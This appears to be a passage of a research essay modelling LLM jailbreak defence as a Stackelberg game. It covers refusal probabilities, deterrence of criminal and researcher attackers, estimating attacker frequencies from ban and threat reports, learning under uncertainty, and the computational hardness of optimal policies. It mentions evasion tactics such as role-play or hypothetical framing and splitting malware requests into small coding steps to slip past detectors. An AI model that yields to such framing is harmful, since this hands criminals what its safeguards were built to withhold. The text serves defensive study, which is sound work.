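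A jailbreak is worth roughly nothing to the defender if the researcher keeps it secret, and may be worth less than nothing if the researcher publishes it before there is a fix, because criminals can copy it. The people in Inie and colleagues' study normally posted their jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. Some of their collections became a resource for model developers, and even professional testers borrowed from them. One interviewee received a complaint that publicising jailbreaks was making them popular.

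Criminals can use the same posts. Hughes and colleagues quote the apparent makers of a chatbot marketed to criminals, who admitted in 2024 that a well-known jailbreak of ChatGPT would work as well or better. So the effect of publication depends largely on whether the developer or the criminals act first. The short life of most jailbreaks suggests that developers often react within days, but a fraudster can send many messages in that time. If some researchers report privately and others publish at once, it makes sense to model them as separate types.

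### The game in full

The simplest version of the game has one kind of request and one lever, the refusal probability $r$. A real policy has many levers, which makes the game much harder to solve. Play goes as follows:

1. The defender commits to $r$.
2. Chance gives each potential sender a type, which the defender cannot see. The prior $p_i$ is the probability of attacker type $i$, and $p_0$ is the probability of a benign user.
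3. Attackers learn $r$, from experience or from each other, and decide whether to try. Benign users send their request whatever $r$ is.
4. The model refuses each request it receives with probability $r$.

An attacker of type $i$ gains $g_i$ from a success and pays $c_i$ for an attempt. Trying therefore has an expected payoff of $(1-r)g_i - c_i$, and giving up has a payoff of 0. The best response is to try when $r$ is below

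$$r_i = 1 - \frac{c_i}{g_i}$$

and to give up when $r$ is above it. This $r_i$ is the deterrence threshold, the lowest refusal probability at which the type no longer finds it worth trying. It depends only on the ratio of cost to gain. Somebody who values the answer at twice the effort gives up once the model refuses half the time. In Han and Zhu's game, which has a single attacker, a jailbreak is worth 1 and attempts are free, so the threshold is 1 and only certain refusal makes trying pointless.

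Let $a_i(r)$ be 1 if type $i$ tries and 0 if it gives up. Let $h_i$ be the defender's loss when type $i$ succeeds, which is negative for researchers who report what they find, and let $b$ be the loss from refusing a benign user. The defender's expected payoff per potential sender is

$$U_D(r) = -\,p_0\,b\,r \;-\; (1-r)\sum_i p_i\,h_i\,a_i(r).$$

The defender chooses the $r$ that maximizes this, knowing that $a_i(r)$ changes with $r$. Payoffs here are relative to an ideal in which every benign user gets an answer and no attacker does. Using a model that answers everybody as the baseline instead would only shift them by a constant.

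The same structure appears in other areas of security. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies it to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The attacker secretly controls some of the devices, and its type describes how many it controls and what they do. The defender maximises its average payoff over the types, given that each type plays a best response.

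Pan and colleagues point out that this solution ignores the clues an attacker's moves give about its type, because the defender's strategy is fixed. They propose a version in which the defender adjusts its strategy as it watches, and they report that this also works against kinds of attack the defender didn't prepare for. A model provider could do something similar by suspending accounts after several suspicious requests. The simple game leaves this out because each attacker makes only one decision, so the defender has no history to learn from.

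### Solving an example by hand

Suppose 1,000 benign users a day send one kind of dual-use request, and each refusal lowers the defender's payoff by 1. Another 230 people a day might try to misuse or test the model, and each tries at most once. All the numbers are invented.

| Type | People per day | Gain from success | Cost of an attempt | Defender's loss per success | Deterrence threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
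| Criminals | 10 | 10 | 2 | 500 | 0.8 |
| Curious users | 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Researchers | 20 | 10 | 1 | −20 | 0.9 |

If everyone tried and the model refused nobody, criminals would cost the defender 5,000 a day and curious users 200, while researchers' reports would save it 400. The defender's expected daily loss is therefore

$$L(r) = 1000\,r + (1-r)\,\big[\,5000\,a_{\text{crim}} + 200\,a_{\text{cur}} - 400\,a_{\text{res}}\,\big].$$

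Dividing by the 1,230 potential senders and changing the sign gives back $U_D(r)$. To find the best $r$, go through the thresholds from the lowest to the highest:

- Below 0.5, everybody tries. The loss is $4800 - 3800r$, which falls as $r$ rises.
- From 0.5 up to 0.8, criminals and researchers try. The loss is $4600 - 3600r$, which is still falling and gets close to 1,720.
- At 0.8 the criminals give up, and the loss drops at once to 720. From there up to 0.9 only researchers try, and the loss is $1400r - 400$, which rises.
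- From 0.9 upwards nobody tries. The loss is $1000r$, and all of it comes from refusing benign users.

The best refusal probability is therefore 0.8. The loss at four values of $r$ breaks down like this:

| Refusal probability | Benign refusals | Criminals | Curious users | Researchers | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 200 | −400 | 4,800 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2,500 | 0 | −200 | 2,800 |
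| 0.8 | 800 | 0 | 0 | −80 | 720 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

When the defender refuses exactly 80% of the time, the criminals are indifferent, and the solution assumes that they stay away, following the convention that ties break in the leader's favour. A defender who doesn't want to rely on this assumption can refuse 81% of the time, for a loss of 734.

If every attacker were trying, a defender that took the number of attacks as fixed would refuse every request, because answering would cause 4,800 of net harm and refusing would lose 1,000 of helpfulness. The defender that expects attackers to react answers 200 more benign users a day and also gets four useful reports, so it loses 280 less.

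Removing the limit of one try per person would leave the threshold at 0.8, because a criminal who doesn't find the first attempt worthwhile has no reason to make a second with the same odds and payoffs. Retries would only increase the number of successes among people who already find it worth trying, and at 0.8 those are the researchers, whose successes the defender wants.

It is more doubtful that each type's gain is fixed. Someone who wants to test a model's limits may find a refusal encouraging, and some of Inie and colleagues' interviewees treated jailbreaking as a game. The assumption makes little difference in this example. If all 200 curious users kept trying at 0.8, about 40 would succeed, and the defender's loss would rise by 40.

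It would matter much more if the criminals worked together. If all ten could use one successful jailbreak, a single attempt would cost 2 and might bring the group 100, so the threshold would rise to 0.98. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a fully coordinated group is equivalent to one attacker who can do everything its members can do together, so a defender should model a gang as a single attacker. People on the forums cooperate only partly. They share jailbreaks, but they also sell each other fake access to Claude.

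If researchers kept their jailbreaks to themselves, they would no longer reduce the defender's loss. The loss from refusing 80% of the time would then be 800, but that would still be the best choice. If researchers published their jailbreaks and each success added more than 25 to the defender's loss, the defender would do better to refuse 90% of the time, so that researchers gave up too.

### Worst cases and simultaneous play

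The worst-case model of La Malfa and colleagues uses no prior over attacker types. It gives a stronger guarantee than a Bayesian model, because a defender that never fails against any type also never fails against any mix of types. But attackers in their model lose nothing by trying, so the defender cannot deter them by making success unlikely. In the example, a defender that never fails would have to refuse every request and lose 1,000 a day.

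A defender could also trust the payoffs in the table but not the number of people of each type. It would prepare for the worst mix and again refuse with probability 0.8, because criminals then stay away however many there are. Knowing the mix helps most when criminals are rare. If there were one criminal a day instead of ten, the defender would lose only 300 by answering everybody, but still 720 by refusing 80% of the time.

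The worst-case approach seems right for harms so severe that a single success is unacceptable, and for new kinds of request when nobody has any idea who will send them. For everyday dual-use requests like the shopkeeper's, a rough prior is probably better than none.

The Stackelberg solution also requires that the defender commit to $r$ and that attackers be able to find it out. If the defender can secretly change $r$ from day to day, the players in effect choose at the same time. The usual solution is then a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which every type of every player plays a best response to the others' strategies, given its beliefs about their types.

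In the example, the Stackelberg solution is not a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. If no criminals are trying, the defender would rather answer everybody, and once it does, the criminals come back. In equilibrium, just enough criminals try to leave the defender indifferent between refusing and answering. If a share $x$ of them try, along with all the researchers, that requires

$$5000x - 400 = 1000,$$

so $x$ is 0.28, or about three criminals a day. The criminals are willing to split in this way only if they are indifferent too, which means that the model refuses 80% of the time. Curious users give up at that level.

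The defender's loss is then $800 + 0.2 \times 1000$, or 1,000 a day. The refusal probability is the same as in the Stackelberg solution, but the defender loses 280 more because, without a commitment, only actual attacks give it a reason to keep refusing. A provider with a good refusal policy should therefore want attackers to know about it.

Bayes–Nash play better suits safeguards that users cannot see, such as a filter that checks only some prompts. Huang, Meng and Jia (2025) model such a system in *Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems*. Users send prompts to small nearby servers, called edge servers, which pass them on to a language model in the cloud. Each edge server can first run a prompt through a detector and block it if it looks malicious. Checking takes time, but blocking a malicious prompt saves the computation needed to answer it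 in the cloud.

The players are benign users, malicious users and the defenders, who own the edge servers. Benign users pick the server that will answer fastest, and malicious users pick the one where they can waste the most computing power. The defenders decide which prompts to check after the attackers have moved, instead of committing first. They don't know which users are malicious, but they update their beliefs at each stage using earlier detection results and each prompt's similarity to known malicious and harmless prompts.

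Huang and colleagues tested the method with 20 simulated users, four of them malicious. Compared with checking nothing, it cut the delay for benign users by about 16% and GPU memory use by nearly 18%. It also did better than checking every prompt.

These results are about speed and computing costs. The defenders' payoff leaves out the harm an answer does, so a request for a rude poem and a request for help with fraud count the same if they take equally long to process. If the detector wrongly blocks a benign user's prompt, the payoffs include only a delay, although that user may never get an answer.

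The game also excludes deterrence, because Huang and colleagues assume that malicious users send harmful or harmless prompts at random, whatever the defenders do. A better detector would block more harmful prompts without reducing the number sent.

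## Estimating how many attackers of each kind there are

In the previous section's numerical example, ten criminals a day might send a certain kind of request, and the defender did best by refusing 80% of the time. With only one criminal a day, it would have done best by answering everybody. To choose a policy, a provider must therefore work out whether the share of criminals is about 0.8% or about 0.08%, even though criminals have good reason to hide what they want.

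The obvious method is to sample conversations at random, work out who sent each one, and count the attackers of each kind. The figures that developers publish mostly come from bans and investigations, and don't measure how many attackers of each kind there are.

### What bans, threat reports and surveys count

The biggest published number is the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

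The almost eightfold rise in banned accounts over half a year doesn't show that the number of criminals rose as much. Anthropic gives one total for all bans, including those for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region. One person can open many accounts, and a better detector finds more of them. The total also leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

Some of the banned users had done nothing wrong. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans. In the second half of 2024, it reversed about 4% of the bans that users appealed (Anthropic, 2025). The share of mistaken bans could be well above 0.4%, since a user who loses an account by mistake may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing.

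Threat reports give much more detail about who the attackers were, but on far fewer cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and states that they "aren't typical misuse". According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts without giving the size of either.

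These reports are good evidence that a type of attacker exists but poor evidence of how common it is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, so each provider sees only part of the activity.

The most systematic of these sources, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers only one type of attacker. It studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

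Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain some of this rise. They also chose the 832 accounts because they had enough detail to classify what each attacker had done, so attackers whom Anthropic stopped early are probably missing. The study can't show what share of Claude's users are cybercriminals, but it can help divide cybercriminals into types. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to write malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network they had broken into, and the average risk score of this smaller group was nearly 10 points above the overall average. A provider might reasonably treat the two groups as separate types and assign a different level of harm to a successful attack by each.

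However, assigning new accounts to these types would be hard. The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, and the most dangerous attackers often looked ordinary in the number and kind of techniques they used.

Surveys reach people no provider has caught. In Grosse and Ebert's UK survey, about a quarter of weekly chatbot users had at some point tried to get round a refusal. But this is a share of people, whereas a provider's logs contain requests, and a fraudster may send hundreds of those in the time a curious user sends three.

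### Why most flags are false alarms

A provider could instead run a detector over all its traffic and count the flags. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 comes from a criminal, and the detector flags 95% of criminal requests and 1% of all others. A million requests then divide as follows:

| | Criminal | Not criminal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Flagged** | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

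Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged requests (about 0.9%) are criminal. A provider that counted every flagged request as criminal would overestimate the number of criminal requests about a hundredfold.

In principle, the provider can correct for false alarms. If a share $f$ of requests gets flagged, the criminal share is

$$p = \frac{f - 0.01}{0.95 - 0.01}.$$

The formula works only if the provider knows the false-alarm rate extremely well. If the provider believes the rate is 1% but it is really 1.1%, the formula gives about 1 criminal request in 860, nearly twelve times the true figure. If the rate is really 0.9% instead, the formula gives a negative number of criminals.

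The same detector is much more useful on a kind of request where criminals make up a larger share of the senders. In the running example, 10 of the 1,230 potential senders are criminals. If all 1,230 sent the request, the detector would flag 9.5 criminals and about 12 other people on average, so 44% of its flags would be correct. This figure is probably too high, because benign dual-use requests look more like criminal ones than ordinary traffic does, which would push the false-alarm rate above 1%. Still, the improvement is a good reason to estimate the mix of types separately for each kind of request, which the game requires anyway.

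Human reviewers can avoid most false alarms, but they need to read many conversations. Suppose they read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no criminal ones. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{30000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/30000$. The provider can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 1 in 10,000. A service with a million conversations a day could still have up to 100 criminal ones daily.

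The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every criminal conversation they read. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 1 in 5,000. They may do much worse on dual-use requests, because they cannot recognise a thief who types the same sentence as the shopkeeper.

Estimating a rate takes more reading than bounding it. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20%, reviewers need to find around 100 cases, which means reading a million conversations. They could read fewer by checking all 10,094 flagged requests from the table and a random 30,000 of the rest. They would find the 95 criminal requests that the detector caught. But even if the 30,000 were all clean, the detector might have missed up to 99 more, so the provider would know only that the total was between 95 and 194.

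A second source of cases can help estimate what the detector misses. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company began investigating a scam network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp. Suppose a provider's own filters find 100 criminal accounts, tips from other companies lead to 50, and 10 accounts are on both lists. The filters caught a fifth of the accounts that the tips led to. If they catch a fifth of all criminal accounts, there are about 500. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. Careless criminals are probably more likely to end up on both lists, which would make the estimate too low.

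### Attackers who stay away

Even a perfect count of the criminal requests in its logs would not give the provider its prior, because the prior also covers people who might send a request but haven't.

When the defender in the example refuses 80% of the time, the criminals and curious users stay away, so the logs record only 1,000 benign users and 20 researchers a day. If the defender used these logs as its prior, it would conclude that nobody meant harm and start answering every request. It would expect to gain 400 a day from researchers' reports, but would actually lose 4,800 a day because the criminals and curious users would come back.

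To find out which attackers are staying away, the provider has to refuse less often and see who attacks. In the example, lowering the refusal rate to 75% would bring the criminals back and raise the daily loss from 720 to 1,900.

Theorists call this kind of shortfall regret, meaning the difference between what a learner would have earned by playing the best fixed commitment from the start and what it earned while learning. Each day at 75% adds 1,180 to the provider's regret. Some regret is unavoidable, but a no-regret learning method makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero. For example, if regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it might be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

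### Learning when the payoffs are known

The problem is easier when the provider already knows each type's payoffs and only has to learn how common each type is. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, prove that a leader in this position can keep its regret growing roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even if it sees only the followers' actions and never learns their types. They also prove that no method can make regret grow more slowly in general.

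One of their methods divides the leader's strategies into regions within which no type changes its behaviour. The example has four such regions, with boundaries at refusal probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The same people try at 0.6 as at 0.7, so what the provider observes at 0.6 also helps it predict the result at 0.7. The method estimates the best payoff available in each region, adds a bonus for regions it has seldom tried, and plays in the region with the highest total. The bonus keeps it from abandoning a region after a few unlucky rounds.

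Knowing the payoffs helps the provider link changes in behaviour to types of attacker. In the example, the provider knows that criminals give up when the refusal probability reaches 80%. If requests drop by ten a day when the provider raises that probability from 79% to 80%, there must be about ten criminals.

This could take a long time in practice. If people arrive independently of each other, a daily total of about 1,030 requests will typically vary by about 32, enough to hide a drop of ten. The provider would need about 80 days of data on each side of the threshold to detect the drop, and its total loss over 80 days would be about 83,000 higher at 79% than at 80%. Square-root regret is a long-run guarantee, and attackers' habits may change before then.

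### Learning when the payoffs are unknown

A provider rarely knows what a jailbreak is worth to a fraudster. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) prove that if a leader knows neither the types' payoffs nor their frequencies, and sees only the followers' actions, no learning method can guarantee that its average regret shrinks towards zero. For any number of rounds, there is some game in which the leader still loses about as much per round at the end as at the start.

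The proof hides a small target in a large space:

1. The leader has three actions, so each of its mixed strategies corresponds to a point in a triangle. Bollini and colleagues cut the triangle into many tiny triangles of equal size.
2. In each version of the game, one tiny triangle is the target. If the leader's strategy lies inside it, every follower plays an action that earns the leader 1. Anywhere else, the leader earns 0.
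3. There are three equally common types of follower. Outside the target, they respond with three different actions, so the leader sees each action a third of the time, wherever its strategy lies. A miss therefore gives no clue about the direction of the target.
4. The leader can only keep guessing. The best guesses are corners where tiny triangles meet, and each of these rules out at most six.

If each side of the triangle is cut into 1,000 parts, there are a million small triangles. After about 41,700 guesses, which would take 114 years at one guess a day, the chance that the leader has not found the target is still at least three quarters. Specifying the followers' payoffs more precisely allows even smaller targets, and each extra bit roughly quadruples the regret that the leader may suffer. For payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, Bollini and colleagues put the minimum regret on the order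 of $2^{64}$. The search eventually ends in any one game, but it can take longer than any provider could wait.

The simple jailbreak game is easier in one respect than this worst case, which was designed to be hard. Each type of attacker tries when the refusal probability is below its threshold and gives up when it is above, so a provider could find the thresholds by raising that probability in small steps. Real policies cover many kinds of request and include partial answers, so a good policy may be harder to find.

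The jailbreak game is also harder because the provider's payoff depends on the attacker's type as well as on the actions. In Bollini and colleagues' model, the leader's payoff depends only on the actions, so the leader knows how much each response hurts it. A provider that sees ten people give up at 80% doesn't know whether they were fraudsters or bored teenagers, so it doesn't know how much their giving up affects its payoff.

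The result changes if the leader learns each follower's type after the round. In the triangle game, the leader could then see which action each type chose, which would give it a clue about where the target lies. Bollini and colleagues describe a method for this case whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. In each stage of the method, the leader counts how often each type appears, works out how the common types respond to different strategies, and discards clearly poor strategies. The next stage repeats these steps with twice the precision.

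At each stage, the method ignores types that are too rare to study. This is safe in the model because every payoff lies between 0 and 1, so a type that appears once in 1,000 rounds can't change the average by more than 0.001. But in the jailbreak example, criminals are rare and cause most of the harm. Rescaling the payoffs to fit a loss of 500 into the range from 0 to 1 shrinks all the others, and the gap between the best policy and refusing everybody becomes about 0.0005 per potential sender. Estimating how common each type is to that precision would take on the order of five million senders, or more than ten years at 1,230 a day.

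### What abuse investigations reveal

A provider comes closest to learning an attacker's type afterwards through an investigation. In the influence operations that OpenAI reported in June 2026, investigators inferred who was behind the accounts from the language of the prompts, the use of VPNs to hide the users' location, and a work report that one group had uploaded to ChatGPT. They concluded that the first group probably worked for a private Chinese company with government clients, but they could not establish which institution the second group belonged to.

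This falls short of what the learning method needs in two ways. The method learns every follower's type, while investigators examine a tiny fraction of accounts, usually ones flagged by a filter or an outside tip. Some types also reveal themselves more readily than others, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak is much easier to identify than a successful fraudster. A provider that took the frequencies from its case files would probably overcount researchers and clumsy criminals and undercount skilled criminals.

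A provider could reduce this bias by investigating a random sample of accounts as thoroughly as it investigates suspicious ones. A sample of a few thousand would be too small to count rare criminals, and many users would object to the intrusion. But it would give a much better estimate of how many benign and curious users send a given kind of dual-use request, which is also part of the mix.

### Attackers who imitate another type

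Both learning results assume that followers respond honestly in each round, without trying to influence what the leader learns. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows what can happen when an attacker does try.

In their example, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. An attack on a guarded target fails, and both sides get 0. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1, and the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. If the defender knew the attacker's payoffs, it would guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker would then gain 3/4 on average from either target. Ties break in the defender's favour, so the attacker would choose A, and the defender would lose 1/4 on average.

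Now suppose the defender has to learn the attacker's preferences by watching its choices, and the attacker behaves as if both targets were worth 1. The defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker then goes for A and gains 3/2 on average instead of 3/4, while the defender loses 1/2 instead of 1/4. The defender can't detect the deception, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally would find them equally good to attack and could behave in the same way.

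Guarding each target equally is the defender's maximin strategy in this game, the one with the best result against the worst possible attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to a maximin strategy. The defender could have worked out that strategy from its own payoffs before the first attack, so it gained nothing by learning.

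Their remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a rule that sets its strategy for each type it might infer. Suppose that whenever the attacker seems to value both targets equally, the defender guards A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who really had those preferences would now strictly prefer to attack B, so the imitator must attack B too and gains only 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by behaving honestly. If the attacker really values the targets equally, the change lowers the defender's payoff by just 0.01.

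This blocks one lie but leaves others. The attacker could still gain about 1.43 by pretending that A was worth 1.1, so the rule has to account for all possible types together. For a finite list of types, Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that maximizes the worst-case ratio of the defender's payoff to what it would get from an honest attacker. Under the resulting rule, no type gains by imitating another. For unknown types, they suggest adding some randomness to which of several equally good targets the attacker is steered towards, so that a liar can't count on the most profitable one.

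In tests on randomly generated games, ignoring manipulation usually reduced the defender's payoff only slightly. The loss was much larger when one of the types the attacker could imitate had interests exactly opposed to the defender's. In those games, the best rule often recovered nearly all of the loss, and the random method usually recovered part of it.

A provider faces a similar problem when it divides a small team of investigators between, say, fraud and malware. A group that cares mainly about malware could make enough fraud attempts to draw investigators away from it. Refusal probabilities are harder to manipulate in this way. In the running example, criminals could pretend to give up at 50%, but they would gain nothing while they kept up the pretence, because they would have to stay away.

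They would profit only if they came back after the provider lowered its refusal probability to 50%. Gan and colleagues leave the attackers' return out of their model. Until the provider noticed, it would lose 2,800 a day instead of the 300 it expected. A well-organised gang or a government might try this, but ten unconnected criminals would be unlikely to, since each would give up profitable attempts for a lower refusal probability that depended on the other nine doing the same.

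Most imitation is probably simpler. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, Russian-language users whose direct requests for malware had failed then asked for coding help one step at a time. A detector that judged each step separately might count them as ordinary programmers, and a detector that relied on credentials would make the same mistake if the credentials were forged. The estimated share of criminals would then fall even if their number stayed the same.

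## Computing the best commitment, and why it is hard

Once a provider has estimated what its attackers want and how common each type is, it still has to find the policy that does best against them. This took a few lines of arithmetic when the provider could adjust only the refusal probability. If it can adjust many things, it has many more cases to consider, sometimes too many for any computer to check one by one.

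### One type of attacker

Suppose a provider has a slow checker that catches every jailbreak it examines. Attackers can disguise a harmful request as a role-play (framing A) or a hypothetical question (framing B). The checker can cover only one framing at a time, so the provider covers A with probability $x$ and B otherwise. Attackers know $x$, but not which framing the checker is currently covering. An attack succeeds if the checker doesn't examine it.

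A criminal gains 10 from a success with A, which draws out a more detailed answer, and 6 from a success with B. The defender loses 100 when A succeeds and 40 when B succeeds. (These numbers are invented.) A criminal therefore expects $10(1-x)$ from A and $6x$ from B, and switches from A to B when $x$ passes 0.625.

The defender can't just minimise its loss for the framing that criminals use now, because a change in $x$ may make them switch. The standard method is to pick one attacker action, find the best commitment that makes that action a best response, and repeat this for every other action. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the defender plays option $i$, and let $R_{ij}$ and $C_{ij}$ be the payoffs to the defender and the attacker when the attacker answers with action $j$. For a chosen action $j$, the defender solves

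$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x}\quad & \sum_i x_i R_{ij} \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i x_i C_{ij} \ \ge\ \sum_i x_i C_{ij'} \quad \text{for every action } j', \\
& \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the defender's expected payoff if the attacker plays $j$. The line below it allows only commitments under which $j$ gives the attacker at least as high an expected payoff as any alternative. Equality is allowed because ties break in the defender's favour. The bottom line requires the $x_i$ to form a probability distribution.

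For criminals and framing A, the constraint is $10(1-x) \ge 6x$, so $x$ can be at most 0.625. The loss is $100(1-x)$, which is lowest at $x = 0.625$, where it equals 37.5. For framing B, $x$ must be at least 0.625, and the loss of $40x$ is lowest at the same point, where it equals 25. The defender should therefore cover A 62.5% of the time and let the criminals use B. If an action were not a best response to any commitment, its program would have no solution and the defender could ignore that action.

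Each of these problems is a linear program, in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An attacker with 20 actions requires only 20 programs. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2009), point out that a simpler method is unlikely, because the special case of solving a two-player zero-sum game is already as hard as linear programming.

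### Two types, and then ten

Now suppose half the attackers are researchers who publish what they find without reporting it. They gain 4 from a success with A and 8 from one with B, perhaps because a jailbreak without role-play impresses their readers more. The defender loses 10 in either case. Researchers expect $4(1-x)$ from A and $8x$ from B, so they switch to B when $x$ passes one third.

The defender has to choose a single $x$ for both types, so it needs one program for each combination of responses:

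| Criminals use | Researchers use | Values of $x$ that produce this | Lowest expected loss per attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | up to 1/3 | 36.7 |
| A | B | 1/3 to 0.625 | 21.9 |
| B | A | none | – |
| B | B | 0.625 and above | 15.625 |

In the last row, criminals contribute $\tfrac12 \times 40x$ to the loss and researchers $\tfrac12 \times 10x$, for a total of $25x$. The best commitment is again $x = 0.625$, with a loss of 15.625. Always covering A would lose 25, and always covering B would lose 55.

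Against researchers alone, the defender would cover A only a third of the time. Criminals determine the best $x$ in the mixed game because their successes harm the defender much more. The best $x$ would drop to one third only if criminals made up less than about 6.5% of attackers.

With $K$ types and $m$ actions for each, there are $m^K$ combinations of responses. Two types with two framings each give four combinations, while ten types with 20 framings each give $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion. A computer that solved a thousand programs a second would need about 325 years to solve one for each combination.

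### What NP-hardness means here

Many of those programs, like the one in the third row, have no solution, and a clever method might find the best combination without trying all the others. But Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 paper, the source of the earlier two-by-two game, proves that computing an optimal mixed strategy to commit to in a two-player Bayesian game is NP-hard, even when the leader has only one type and each follower type has only two actions. This is a strong reason to think that no method can always find the best combination quickly.

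NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Such a method would mean that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, but nobody has proved or disproved it.

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to show that a fast method for it would also solve some other problem already known to be NP-hard. A convenient choice here is the puzzle of finding the largest group of people at a party in which nobody knows anybody else. In the version that Letchford and colleagues describe, each person becomes a type of follower, and the leader can't get two acquaintances to both do what it wants. The following payoffs achieve this for a party of $N$ people:

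1. The leader has one action for each person, and the $N$ follower types are equally common.
2. A follower can cooperate, which gives the leader 1, or not, which gives both players 0.
3. Cooperating pays a follower $1$ if the leader plays that follower's own action, $-2$ if it plays an acquaintance's action, and $-1/N$ if it plays anyone else's.
4. For two acquaintances both to cooperate, the leader would have to play each one's action at least twice as often as the other's. It could do so only by never playing either, and then neither would cooperate.
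5. If the leader plays the actions of a group of strangers equally often, everyone in the group cooperates.

The leader's best payoff is therefore the size of the largest group of mutual strangers divided by $N$. For example, if Ann knows Bo and Bo knows Cy, but Ann and Cy are strangers, the leader should split its play between Ann's action and Cy's, for a payoff of 2/3. A fast method for computing optimal commitments would also solve the party puzzle quickly.

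The theorem describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with the size of the game. Particular games, even large ones, can still be easy to solve, and the framing game obviously is.

### Approximate answers and worst cases

Even a nearly optimal policy can be hard for a provider to compute. Letchford and colleagues prove that, when all the leader's payoffs are zero or more, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a share of the best payoff much larger than $1/K$ unless P = NP, where $K$ is the number of types.

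A simple method guarantees $1/K$ of the best payoff. The leader picks one of the $K$ types at random and plays the best commitment against that type alone. With probability $1/K$ it has picked the type it faces, and then it does at least as well as the overall best commitment would. Trying all $K$ of these commitments and keeping the best does at least as well as picking one at random. In the framing game, the two candidates are one third and 0.625, and the better one happens to be optimal. With ten types, though, the method guarantees only a tenth of the best payoff, which is too weak a guarantee to be of much use.

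The best commitment is harder to compute when the defender prepares for the worst type instead of averaging over a prior. Letchford and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can reliably distinguish games in which the leader can secure an expected payoff of 1 against every type from games in which some type can always hold that payoff to 0. In the earlier refusal example, the defender could prepare for the worst mix by hand only because it had a single variable to set.

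A provider may also know an attacker's gains only roughly. In an example adapted from Letchford and colleagues, success with either framing, A or B, is worth between 1 and 2 to the attacker, and the defender gets 1 for each attack it stops. If the defender covered A more than two thirds of the time, the attacker would certainly use B, and the defender would stop fewer than a third of attacks. Covering each framing half the time stops half of the attacks whatever the gains are, and this is the best the defender can guarantee. The general version of this problem, with a range for every payoff, is also NP-hard.

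### Whose secrets make the problem hard

In a jailbreak game, the defender doesn't know the attacker's type, but attackers may also be unsure about the defender, for instance about how much a provider worries about a particular kind of misuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare the two kinds of uncertainty in games where the leader can also promise payments that depend on the outcome, as a provider might by offering rewards for reported jailbreaks.

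If only the leader has hidden types, linear programming still finds the best mixed commitment. The leader chooses separate probabilities for each of its types, which adds variables to each program, but there is still only one follower type, so the number of programs equals the number of follower actions. If the leader can't randomise, the problem becomes NP-hard, because the leader must choose one action for each type and the combinations multiply again.

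When only the follower has hidden types, the problem is hard even if the leader has a single action and chooses only the payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a fast method for solving it would also solve a difficult pricing problem, in which a shop sets prices for many items without knowing which kind of customer will come in, and each customer buys at most one item. A provider that sets rewards for several kinds of jailbreak faces a similar problem, since each researcher will look for the kind that pays best for the effort. The hardness result rests on a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

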